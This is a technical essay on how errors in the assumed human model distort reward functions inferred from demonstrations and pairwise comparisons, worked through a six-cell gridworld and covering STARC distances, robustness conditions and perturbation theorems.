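# How errors in the human model distort rewards inferred from comparisons and from demonstrations

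## Inferring rewards from demonstrations and from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a computer agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function defines the task by giving a number to every step the agent might take. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, and reward learning is the attempt to infer one from human data. Most of that data consists of demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration records the states a person visited and the actions they took while doing a task. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a comparison, a person is shown two behaviours and says which they prefer. Learning from comparisons is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

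Demonstrations and comparisons are only indirect evidence of a person's reward function. To infer it, a learning algorithm needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how the reward function produces what the person does or says they prefer. Every human model in use is wrong about something, such as how often people make mistakes, how steeply they discount the future, what they believe about their surroundings, or what they attend to when they judge. These errors distort the inferred reward, and the same error can distort it differently depending on whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons.

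### A small gridworld

The usual setting for all of this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes an action in a state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') for going from state s to state s' by action a, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Six cells are enough to show the parts at work:

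| S (start) | P (puddle) | G (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

A walker starts at S, moves one cell at a time without leaving the grid, and stops at G. Entering the goal pays 10, entering the puddle costs 3, and every other move pays 0. Let γ be 0.9. (The grid is only an illustration, and the figures computed on it below are arithmetic, not published findings.)

A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step before it. With γ = 0.9, going straight through the puddle returns −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. The detour through D, E and F returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so it is better even though it is longer.

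The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. At the start, Q*(S, down) is 7.29 and Q*(S, right) is 6. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a), is the Q-value of an action minus the Q-value of the best action in the same state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so at the start it is 0 for down and −1.29 for right. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by their expected return.

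### Models of a demonstrator

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat three human models of demonstrations as standard. They call a human model a "behavioural model".

The oldest is optimality. The person takes an action only if no other action in that state has a higher Q-value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max_b Q*(s, b)

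An optimal walker always goes down from S, so a single recorded step into the puddle either contradicts the model or forces the learner to conclude that the puddle is not so bad.

The Boltzmann model makes room for mistakes. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The number β is the noise level, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Researchers also call it temperature or rationality. The walker goes down from S 78 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 98 per cent of the time when β = 3. Under this model, mistakes that lose more reward are less common.

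Maximum causal entropy, the remaining model, starts from a different objective. The person maximises expected return plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably:

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the person's choice in a state, a measure of how spread out the choice is, and α is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises this objective has the Boltzmann shape again, with 1/α in the place of β and a "soft" Q-value in the place of the optimal one:

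Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s', b) / α) ]

The two noisy models have similar formulas but make different assumptions about how the demonstrator plans. A Boltzmann demonstrator may make a mistake now but values each action as if every later action will be perfect, whereas a maximum-entropy demonstrator takes the randomness of their own later behaviour into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of two train routes, one direct and one slightly faster if the traveller misses no connection. A traveller who knows they might miss one may sensibly take the direct train. On the grid, with α = 1, the maximum-entropy walker goes down from S 84 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the Boltzmann walker, because the longer route passes through more cells that offer a choice and so collects more of the entropy bonus.

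### The model of a comparison

For comparisons one model has dominated. A person sees two segments, σ₁ and σ₂, which are finite stretches of a trajectory. Write G(σ) for the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Then the probability that the person prefers σ₁ is a logistic function of the difference:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)]))

Under this model, a person is equally likely to pick either of two clips with equal partial returns, and nearly certain to pick the one with the higher return when the gap is large. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this model to train deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, and the algorithm fitted the reward function that made the recorded answers most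 probable. The method was attractive because people can often recognise behaviour that they could not demonstrate. For example, most people can recognise a backflip but would struggle to steer a simulated robot through one.

Two of Christiano and colleagues' modeling choices matter for what can go wrong. They summed the rewards in a clip without discounting, thereby assuming that people do not care when in the clip things happen, though they noted that a discount would also have been reasonable. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make some errors even on easy pairs, whereas the logistic formula alone lets the error rate fall to zero. Their formula omits β. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) also usually omit it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, reasoning that rescaling the reward has the same effect. Their main objection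 is to partial return itself, which they propose to replace with regret, a measure of how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models both comparisons and demonstrations as Boltzmann choices from a set of options. The set contains two trajectories in a comparison and every possible trajectory in a demonstration. On the grid, the two kinds of choice have the same probability in one case. A person who judges by discounted return with β = 1 and compares the complete puddle path with the complete detour picks the detour 78 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the Boltzmann walker sets out on it.

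If both clips are cut after two moves, the puddle path has already reached the goal, with a discounted partial return of 6, while the detour has only reached E, with a partial return of 0. Under the standard model, the same person then prefers the puddle clip more than 99 per cent of the time, even though their reward function hasn't changed. The walker at S goes down because of a reward three moves further on, and the two-move clip ends before that.

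A demonstration reflects the person's planning. The Q-value in the demonstration formulas depends on the discount rate, on where actions lead, and on how well the person expects to act later, and a learner that is wrong about any of these will misinterpret the action. In a comparison, the person judges behaviour that is already laid out. If they judge it by partial return, they don't need to predict anything, and the formula contains no transition function or optimal continuation. This difference determines which errors can affect the rewards inferred from each source.

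### Misspecification

Let g be the process that really produces the data and f the human model that the learner assumes. The true reward function is R*, so the learner observes g(R*). It then looks for a reward function R_H that would have produced the same data under its own assumption, that is, one with

f(R_H) = g(R*)

The model is correct if f and g are the same function and misspecified if they differ. Skalse and Abate state this definition for the limit of infinite data, which removes sampling error and leaves only modelling error. The data can be a policy or a set of preference probabilities, so the definition applies to both demonstrations and comparisons. Robustness is the separate question of whether a given difference between f and g does any harm.

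There is little hope of eliminating the gap between behavioural models and human behaviour. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would have to answer many of the open questions in psychology, and researchers have already detected differences between human demonstrations and data synthesised from the standard models. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate expect every behavioural model to stay partly wrong, except perhaps in some very narrow domains. That seems right, so research should focus on how large the resulting reward errors are.

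### Different rewards that fit the same data

Even with a correct human model, the data do not determine a single reward function. Some differences between rewards do not affect the data, and failing to detect them is not an error if they do not affect behaviour either. Three such differences matter throughout the theory.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every move, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state (and 0 to a state where the task ends). On the grid, let Φ be 10 at the puddle and 0 everywhere else. The reward for entering the puddle changes from −3 to −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, and the reward for stepping from the puddle to the goal changes from 10 to 0. The puddle path still returns 6 and the detour still returns 7.29, even though the new reward seems to describe a person who loves puddles and is indifferent to reaching the goal from one. Along any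 complete path, the added terms, once discounted, sum to −Φ of the starting state. Every path from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Suppose, for this example only, that the move from D to E succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker at D. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same expected value as a reward of +1 for reaching E and −4 for staying at D, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so replacing one with the other changes no policy's expected return. S'-redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that can never happen, such as a jump from S to F.

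Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the rewards on the grid gives the detour a return of 14.58 and the puddle path a return of 12, so the detour still ranks higher.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given environment and discount rate, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

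*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what each source can reveal about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct model. Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. If β is known, they also reveal the reward's scale. At S, for example, the walker goes down 78 per cent of the time with the original rewards and 93 per cent of the time with doubled rewards. The remaining ambiguity does not affect how policies are ranked, so a learner with the right model recovers the right policy ordering.

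Demonstrations by a perfectly optimal person reveal less about the reward. If the penalty for the puddle on the grid rises from 3 to 300, the best action in every cell stays the same. But a policy of walking through the puddle to the goal goes from better to far worse than one of wandering on dry cells forever. We cannot distinguish these two rewards from optimal behaviour alone, even though they rank policies differently.

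Comparisons of segments can reveal more than any of these. Skalse and colleagues show that the answers fix the reward of every possible transition exactly, provided that people follow the logistic model with a known β and that pairs of every kind are available, including single moves. In the grid, for example, a person asked to compare single steps prefers the step into the puddle to the step down to D about 5 per cent of the time under the original reward, and more than 99 per cent of the time under the shaped reward. The shaping terms cancel along a complete path, but in a segment of n moves they leave a remainder of γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, shaping with the same Φ at every starting state again has no effect on their answers.

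This precision depends on the noise. Error-free choices reveal only which segment is better, but when a person errs in the Boltzmann manner, the frequency of their mistakes also reveals by how much. Skalse and colleagues point out that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people's errors may not take that form. With demonstrations, rewards that differ by S'-redistribution are equivalent only under the transition probabilities of the environment where the learning took place. If the learned reward is used in an environment with different probabilities, the difference between those rewards can matter a great deal.

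### Measuring the error in a learned reward

Comparing the damage done by different modelling errors requires a measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one. A lenient standard is that both rewards have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate consider this sufficient where an optimal policy can be computed, but in most complex environments it cannot, and an agent will settle on a policy that is well short of optimal. It is then safer to require that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

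The Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards, the obvious measure, does badly by this standard. If R is the grid's reward function, R and 100R order all policies alike but are about 1,460 apart, even though only four moves carry a reward (two into the puddle, two into the goal). In contrast, 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.3 apart but order policies in exactly opposite ways, so the agent that maximises −0.01R seeks out puddles and avoids the goal. A theorem that bounds Euclidean error may therefore guarantee almost nothing about behaviour.

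Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, built a family of distances that avoid both failures. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and the idea is to remove the differences that do not matter before measuring what is left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the following version. Collect all the reward functions that potential shaping and S'-redistribution can produce from R, and let c(R) be the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Divide it by that length, so that scale no longer counts:

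s(R) = c(R) / ‖c(R)‖₂

(If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.) The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the standardised rewards:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖₂

The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when they rank policies the same way. For example, the distance is 0 between R and 100R, but 1 between 0.01R and −0.01R. For nontrivial rewards, it equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between c(R₁) and c(R₂).

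For example, suppose a single state has three actions, worth 2, 1 and 0. With one state, potential shaping can only add the same constant to every reward, so the shortest version is the one whose average is zero, (1, 0, −1). A learned reward of (12, 11, 10) standardises to the same vector and has distance 0, while a learned reward of (0, 1, 2) has distance 1. If the learner gets the best action right but swaps the other two, with (2, 0, 1), the shortest version is (1, −1, 0), the angle is 60 degrees, and the distance is 0.5. That is large for a reward whose optimal policy is correct, but it is justified if the agent might never find that policy, because the learned reward would increase when the agent switched from the second action to the third, which loses half of the true range.

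The link to lost return holds in general. Let J₁ be expected return under the true reward R₁, and J₂ expected return under the learned reward R₂. Suppose an agent changes from policy π₁ to policy π₂, and the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true loss obeys

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. They prove a matching lower bound too: for any two rewards there is some approved change of policy whose true loss is at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small STARC distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only within constant factors.

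The worst case need not be the typical one, so experiments also tested how closely the distances track the actual loss. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for the earlier measures EPIC and DARD. Estimates of the distance can still be inaccurate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, sampling noise raised the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards to about 0.9 when the true value was 0, although the estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. The theorems cover finite sets of states and actions, and the distance always refers to one environment and one discount rate.

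## When a wrong human model still yields the right reward: worst-case results

With a distance between reward functions, we can state precisely when a wrong human model does no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) first treated a learned reward as good enough if it fell in the same class as the true one, such as the class of all rewards that rank policies in the same order. Classes don't distinguish a nearly right reward from a badly wrong one, so Skalse and Abate later replaced them with a distance, usually the STARC distance. Their results are about the worst case, meaning what a learner with unlimited data can guarantee for every reward function the person might have.

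### Four conditions for robustness

With f and g as before, let d be a distance between reward functions and ε the largest error we will accept. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if the following hold for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ under consideration:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Some reward function R satisfies f(R) = g(R₁).
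4. f and g are different functions.

Condition 1 is the guarantee that any reward R₁ the learner might infer from the data lies within ε of the true reward R₂, whatever R₂ is.

Condition 2, which we can call identification, constrains f even though the data come from g. Skalse and Abate include it to exclude cases where the learner succeeds by luck. Suppose that rewards A and A' are nearly equal, that B and B' are nearly equal, and that the two pairs are far apart. Suppose also that f predicts the same policy for A' and B, so it cannot distinguish them. The real person does what f predicts for A when their reward is A or A', and what f predicts for B' when it is B or B'. The learner is then nearly right every time, but only because the person never follows the policy that f predicts for both A' and B.

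Condition 3 (coverage) ensures that the learner never receives data to which its model assigns zero probability. If f predicts only deterministic policies and the person does not always take the same action in a given state, no reward function fits, and the result depends on how the algorithm handles this. This is a minor worry for the Boltzmann model, which excludes only policies that never take some action. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as very unlikely rather than impossible. Condition 4 is a matter of terminology, since it would be odd to call a model robust to misspecification with itself.

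A single bad pair of rewards breaks the guarantee, even if the learner does well on nearly all others. But the conditions apply only to the rewards under consideration. If we know, for example, that the true reward depends only on certain features, we can exclude all other reward functions. Restricting the set in this way can also give a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a set of simple rewards contains the true one with probability 95 per cent, and the learner picks a simple reward whenever one fits. Robustness on that set then ensures an error of at most ε with probability at least 95 per cent.

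The conditions also limit how small an error any human model can guarantee for a given person. Suppose the person would produce identical data under R₁ and R₂. The learner returns the same R₃ in both cases, and if R₃ is within ε of each, then R₁ and R₂ are within 2ε of each other. Two rewards with opposite policy orderings are at distance 1, so if a person behaves identically under both, no human model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

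### Which errors are harmless

For models that identify the policy ordering when they are correct, as the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models do, Skalse and Abate give a complete answer. Such a model f is ε-robust to a different process g if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is some function that turns each reward into another at most ε away. The person must therefore behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward.

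If g has this form, f is ε-robust to g because the learner sees f(t(R)) and returns a reward at distance 0 from t(R), which is within ε of R. Conversely, if f is ε-robust to g, coverage guarantees a reward that explains g(R) under f, and that reward is within ε of R by condition 1. Taking it as t(R) gives g the required form.

Under the STARC distance, t may apply any potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling, plus one change that is small compared with the length of c(R), the shortest equivalent version of the reward. Shaping and S'-redistribution do not change a Boltzmann policy. Scaling changes the policy but not the policy ordering, so a wrong β alone does no harm with Boltzmann demonstrations.

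The words "small compared with" matter because a bias of fixed size is harmless only where the person has enough at stake to outweigh it. In the earlier example, a single state has three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a Boltzmann person with β = 1 chooses the middle action as if its reward were 0.2 higher. The learner then infers rewards of 2, 1.2 and 0, up to a constant, and the STARC distance from the truth is only 0.06. (The figures here and in the other worked examples are arithmetic, not published findings.) If the true rewards are a hundred times smaller (0.02, 0.01 and 0) and the bias stays the same, the learner infers 0.02, 0.21 and 0. The middle action now looks best by far, and the distance is 0.68. The definition requires a small error for every reward, so a bias of fixed size does not satisfy it.

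If the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates a much wider range of demonstrators. Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates a demonstrator if and only if they take every action with positive probability and their most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The distribution of their other actions does not matter. Suppose a person takes the best of the three actions half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, regardless of their rewards. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers rewards of 0.69, 0 and 0 from this behaviour, so it identifies the best action correctly. The STARC distance is 0.26 if the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, but 0.48 if they are 2, 1.9 and 0, because the learner then treats a nearly optimal action as no better than the worst. The guarantee does not cover maximum-entropy demonstrators,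 because they may prefer a suboptimal action that keeps more options open.

### Small changes in behaviour

In practice nobody knows g, so a list of the processes to which a model is robust is of limited use. It would be more helpful to know that a model that predicts behaviour almost correctly also yields an almost correct reward. Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if the policies f(R) and g(R) differ by at most δ for every reward function R. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to every such g that satisfies coverage. This robustness would also cover sampling error, because a policy estimated from finitely many demonstrations is a perturbation of the true one.

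They show that f is robust in this sense if and only if it is ε/δ-separating, which means that any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. This property depends only on f. To see why separation is sufficient, suppose the person has reward R₂ and the learner returns R₁. Then f(R₁) equals the observed policy g(R₂), which is within δ of f(R₂), so by separation R₁ is within ε of R₂.

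To see why this condition is necessary, suppose two rewards are more than ε apart but their predicted policies are within δ of each other. Imagine a person who behaves under each of these rewards as the model predicts for the other, and who fits the model exactly under all other rewards. This person's behaviour never differs from the prediction by more than δ, yet whichever of the two rewards the person has, the learner infers the other.

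The main theorem on perturbations is that no continuous model is ε/δ-separating under the STARC distance, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the rewards makes only a small change in the policy. Both the Boltzmann and the maximum-entropy models are continuous.

Two actions in a single state are enough to show the reason. Let β = 1, and let the second action pay 0. If the first action pays 0.01, the person chooses it with probability

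1 / (1 + exp(−0.01)) = 0.5025,

and if it pays −0.01, with probability 0.4975. The two rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. But the choice probabilities differ by only 0.005. An error of that size in the human model is enough to reverse the inferred preference. So is ordinary sampling error: about 160,000 observed choices are needed before a probability of 0.5025 lies two standard errors above one half. Smaller rewards bring the probabilities closer still, while the distance stays at 1.

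A person with such rewards hardly cares which action they take, and Skalse and Abate agree that the example is not very worrying by itself. People are unlikely to have rewards so close to zero, and a learning algorithm is unlikely to return them. But the theorem still holds if we consider only reward functions above some minimum size, or only those of a fixed Euclidean length. It holds for any set that contains all reward functions of one fixed length, because shaping can bring a near-zero reward up to that length.

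In the single state, with γ = 0.9, shaping with Φ = −100 adds 10 to the reward of both actions. The rewards (10.005, 9.995) and (9.995, 10.005) both have a length of about 14.14, so neither is small, but nearly all of that length comes from the added constant. The constant doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the difference between the two actions' rewards. That difference is again 0.01, so the probabilities are still 0.5025 and 0.4975.

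This suggests measuring size only after removing the shaping. The following derivation, which is not a published result, shows that this works. Consider only rewards R for which c(R) has length at least m > 0 and R has length at most M. Suppose f is continuous and identifies the policy ordering when it is correct. The pairs of rewards at distance ε or more then form a closed and bounded set. On this set, the difference between the two predicted policies varies continuously and is never 0, so it has a smallest value above 0. The model is ε/δ-separating for every δ below that value. For example, if the rewards of two actions differ by at least 1, the better action has a probability of at least 0.73 and the worse at most 0.27, so each probability must change by at least 0.46 to reverse the inferred preference.

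The upper limit M is needed because different large rewards can produce almost identical policies. With β = 1, a person with rewards of 20, 10 and 0 takes the first action more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and so does a person with rewards of 20, 0 and 10. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is nevertheless 0.5. Demonstrations are thus uninformative when a person almost never makes a mistake, as well as when they are nearly indifferent.

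I therefore read the theorem as requiring one more assumption, that the differences the person cares about are neither tiny nor enormous compared with the noise in their choices. This is often plausible, but demonstrations alone cannot establish it, and the smaller the smallest difference that matters, the less error in the human model we can tolerate. Errors about the discount rate or the environment distort the inferred reward in a different way, even when rewards are not small.

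### Extending the definition to comparisons

The four conditions do not require f to return a policy. In the 2023 version, Skalse and Abate let the model map each reward function to an element of any set, and in their longer treatment they offer their tools for analyzing other kinds of reward learning. Their theorems on misspecification, however, concern demonstrations.

For comparisons, let f(R) be a table that lists, for every pair of segments, the probability that the person prefers the first. The four conditions then apply unchanged. So do the characterisation g(R) = f(t(R)) and the equivalence between separation and perturbation robustness, because their proofs don't rely on f(R) being a policy. This extension and everything below about misspecified comparisons are derived here.

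The first question is identification, meaning whether two rewards that order policies differently can give the same table. The results of Skalse and colleagues rule this out for the logistic model with a known β, both for complete trajectories and for segments of every length, and their proofs show how the answers determine the reward.

If each complete trajectory is compared with one reference trajectory, the log-odds of each answer, divided by β, give the difference between the two returns. The answers therefore determine every return up to one shared constant. Shaping with equal Φ at every starting state adds such a constant, so these comparisons cannot detect it. They also leave the rewards of moves that no trajectory can reach undetermined. Neither ambiguity affects the policy ordering, so identification holds with ε = 0.

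For segments of every length, the proof compares a single move with an empty segment, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. If P is the probability that the person prefers the move, then

R(s, a, s') = (1/β) log( P / (1 − P) ).

Only the rewards of impossible moves stay open.

Segment comparisons therefore detect potential shaping, whereas demonstrations cannot. Shaping lowers Q*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, and the value of the best action by the same amount, so every optimal advantage stays the same, and the Boltzmann policy with it. But the remainder that shaping leaves in a segment's return generally differs from one segment to another. The grid, with Φ equal to 10 at the puddle and 0 elsewhere and β = 1, gives these probabilities:

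| What the person does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goes down from S in a demonstration | 78% | 78% |
| Prefers the complete detour to the complete puddle path | 78% | 78% |
| Prefers the move from P to G to the move from F to G | 50% | under 0.01% |
| Prefers stepping from S into the puddle to an empty segment | 5% | 99.8% |

Comparing two segments with the same first state, last state and number of moves cannot detect shaping, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount.

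Comparisons also detect S'-redistribution. In the earlier example of the unreliable move from D to E, a reward that gives 0 for either outcome produces the same demonstrations as one that gives +1 for success and −4 for failure. But a person comparing a clip of a success with a clip of a failure prefers the success 50 per cent of the time under the first reward and 99.3 per cent under the second.

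The distinction matters only if the learned reward is used in another environment. If the move succeeded only half the time there, the expected rewards would be 0 and −1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities, a reward that fits the original demonstrations can have any expected value. Segment comparisons do not have this problem for all moves that were possible in the original environment, provided that the logistic model is right.

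### Clips of equal length, and answers without noise

The result for segments assumes that all segments can be compared, including with an empty segment, which is rather artificial. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work, but one case follows from the logistic formula (again a derivation). If every segment has exactly n moves and none runs past the end of the task, adding a constant k to the reward of every move adds nk to the return of every segment, and this cancels in every comparison.

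In a task that never ends, adding such a constant is a form of potential shaping and leaves the order of policies unchanged. In a task that ends, policies differ in how long they take, so the constant can change their order. On the grid, adding −1 to every move gives the puddle path a return of 4.1 and the detour 3.85, so the puddle path becomes the better choice. Adding 2 to every move makes wandering forever worth 20, compared with 14.2 for the detour. People's answers about clips of equal length would be the same whichever constant was added.

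In the extreme case, a reward of +1 for every move and a reward of −1 for every move both predict 50 per cent for every pair of equal-length clips, even though the first favours never finishing and the second favours finishing at once. The distance between these rewards is 1, so identification fails for every ε below 1, even when the logistic model is correct. Including some comparisons between clips of different lengths is enough to determine the constant.

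Noise also affects how much the answers reveal about the reward. Error-free answers reveal only the order of segments, and how closely that order determines the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example at each extreme. In the first, a single state has two actions worth 1 and 1 + γ, so taking the first action twice is worth as much as taking the second once. That tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so the order of segments determines the reward up to scale. In the second, there is no choice of action, and the environment gives a positive reward once and nothing afterwards. Any positive value for that reward produces the same order.

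The second kind of ignorance can lead to wrong decisions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes, each of which ends the task, have rewards of 10, 6 and 0. A person who makes no errors would rank them in the same order if the middle reward were 4. But an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes has an expected reward of 5, so the agent should choose the middle outcome if its reward is 6 and the gamble if it is 4. If people could also compare gambles over complete trajectories, their error-free answers would determine the policy ordering.

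### Which errors in comparisons are harmless

Coverage is a much stricter condition for comparisons than for demonstrations. Any policy that takes each action with positive probability is a Boltzmann policy for some reward function, so the Boltzmann model can fit any such demonstrator. The logistic model can fit a person's comparisons only if the log-odds of preferring A to B and of preferring B to C add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C.

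Random answers already violate this. Suppose that A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, that β = 1, and that one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The person prefers A to B 70.8 per cent of the time, B to C 70.8 per cent of the time, and A to C 84.3 per cent of the time. A logistic model that fits the first two figures must predict 85.5 per cent for the third. No reward function reproduces all three, so the learner must choose the best fit, and the reward it infers depends on how it measures fit. With enough data, however, a researcher can see from the mismatch that the model is wrong.

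Where coverage does hold, the harmless errors are again those that amount to a slightly different reward. With segments, one such error occurs when a person judges a clip by the progress it makes as well as the rewards in it, while the learner assumes plain discounted return with the right discount rate. The person adds γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) to the return, where Φ is how promising a state looks to them.

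On the grid, suppose Φ is 5 at E and 0 elsewhere, and both paths from S are cut after two moves. The puddle clip is still worth 6, but the detour clip, which ends at E, is now worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 instead of 0. With β = 1, the person prefers the puddle clip 88 per cent of the time instead of more than 99 per cent. The learner therefore overestimates the reward for every move into E by 4.5 and underestimates the reward for every move out of E by 5. Together, these errors are potential shaping, so the full detour still has a return of 7.29, the full puddle path still has a return of 6, and the STARC distance is 0.

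The error becomes serious with a slight change: the person credits a clip for where it ends but forgets to subtract the value of where it began, and every clip shows a single move. The learner then adds 4.5 to the reward for every move into E and subtracts nothing for moves out of it. An agent that maximises this reward walks back and forth between D and E forever, because doing so returns 21.3 and finishing the detour returns only 11.3. The person in the earlier example also credited promising positions, but subtracted the value of the starting position, which left the policy ordering intact.

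### The perturbation theorem for comparisons

The continuity argument also applies to comparisons (a derivation). If clips have a maximum length and the difference between two tables is the largest difference in any answer's probability, the logistic model is continuous in the rewards. For any reward function R that does not rank all policies equally, aR and −aR have opposite policy orderings for every positive a, but as a approaches 0, every answer's probability under both rewards approaches 50 per cent. The logistic model is therefore not ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. For example, a person comparing single moves worth 0.01 and 0 picks the first with probability 0.5025, and if the first is worth −0.01 instead, with probability 0.4975. These are the same probabilities as in the demonstrations.

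Fixing the length of the reward function does not help here either, although comparisons do detect the shaping that supplies the length. Under either of the earlier rewards, (10.005, 9.995) or (9.995, 10.005), a person almost always prefers a clip of two moves to a clip of one, because the extra move adds about 10 to the total reward. The learner can therefore measure the constant accurately. But the constant does not affect which action is better, and when the person compares the two actions, the choice probabilities are still 0.5025 and 0.4975. The extra information that comparisons give over demonstrations in a fixed environment is about differences that do not affect the policy ordering, so it does not prevent this failure. The remedy is again to require that c(R) is not too short, R is not too long, and the comparisons satisfy identification. Some positive perturbation is then tolerable.

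Comparisons, unlike demonstrations, allow small reward differences to be amplified by using longer clips. Suppose the person adds up rewards without discounting and compares a clip that repeats the first action 100 times with one that repeats the second 100 times. A difference of 0.01 per move becomes a difference of 1, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.5025 and 0.4975. Differences don't accumulate this way for a Boltzmann demonstrator, whose choice reflects only a single departure from optimal behaviour. If the person comparing clips discounts at a rate of 0.9, the gain is much smaller, because even an endless clip multiplies the difference by only 10, which gives a probability of 0.525. For any fixed maximum length, the learner still fails when rewards are small enough. Longer clips also increase reliance on the human model, since they help only if people add up a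 hundred tiny differences without becoming noisier.

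## How reward error grows with model error when a reward is fitted to data

The worst-case theory assumes that the learner finds a reward function that explains the data exactly. In practice, a learner usually takes a family of reward functions with a few adjustable parameters, θ, and picks the values that make the data most probable. This method, maximum likelihood, returns an estimate even when no reward in the family explains the data exactly, so we can ask how far the estimate moves from the true reward as the human model gets worse.

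### The best fit under a wrong model

Suppose that in some situation the person picks option a with probability p(a), while the human model with parameters θ predicts q_θ(a). With unlimited data, the average negative log-likelihood is

−Σ_a p(a) log q_θ(a) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q_θ)

The entropy H(p) does not depend on θ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q_θ(a)), is 0 when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The estimate therefore settles on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the person's behaviour in KL divergence, averaged over the situations in the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use this decomposition in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* to show that the true parameters give the best fit when the model of comparisons is correct.

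When the model is wrong, the best fit depends on which questions the data contain. The earlier example had three options with returns of 2, 1 and 0 and a person who answers one question in ten at random. If all three pairs appear equally often, the logistic model's best fit works out to 1.72, 0.86 and 0, up to a constant, which is the true reward on a smaller scale. If the data never compare the second option with the third, the fit is 1.68, 0.79 and 0. If they never compare the first with the second, it is 1.68, 0.89 and 0. A correct model would give the same fit in all three cases.

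Cyclic preferences are an extreme case because no scalar reward can represent them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives consistency guarantees that hold when the logistic model is wrong, with extra terms for the approximation error, but these don't remove that limit. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same reward. If the person is never asked to compare C with A, the best fit gives A the highest reward and C the lowest.

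### A small model error with a large reward error

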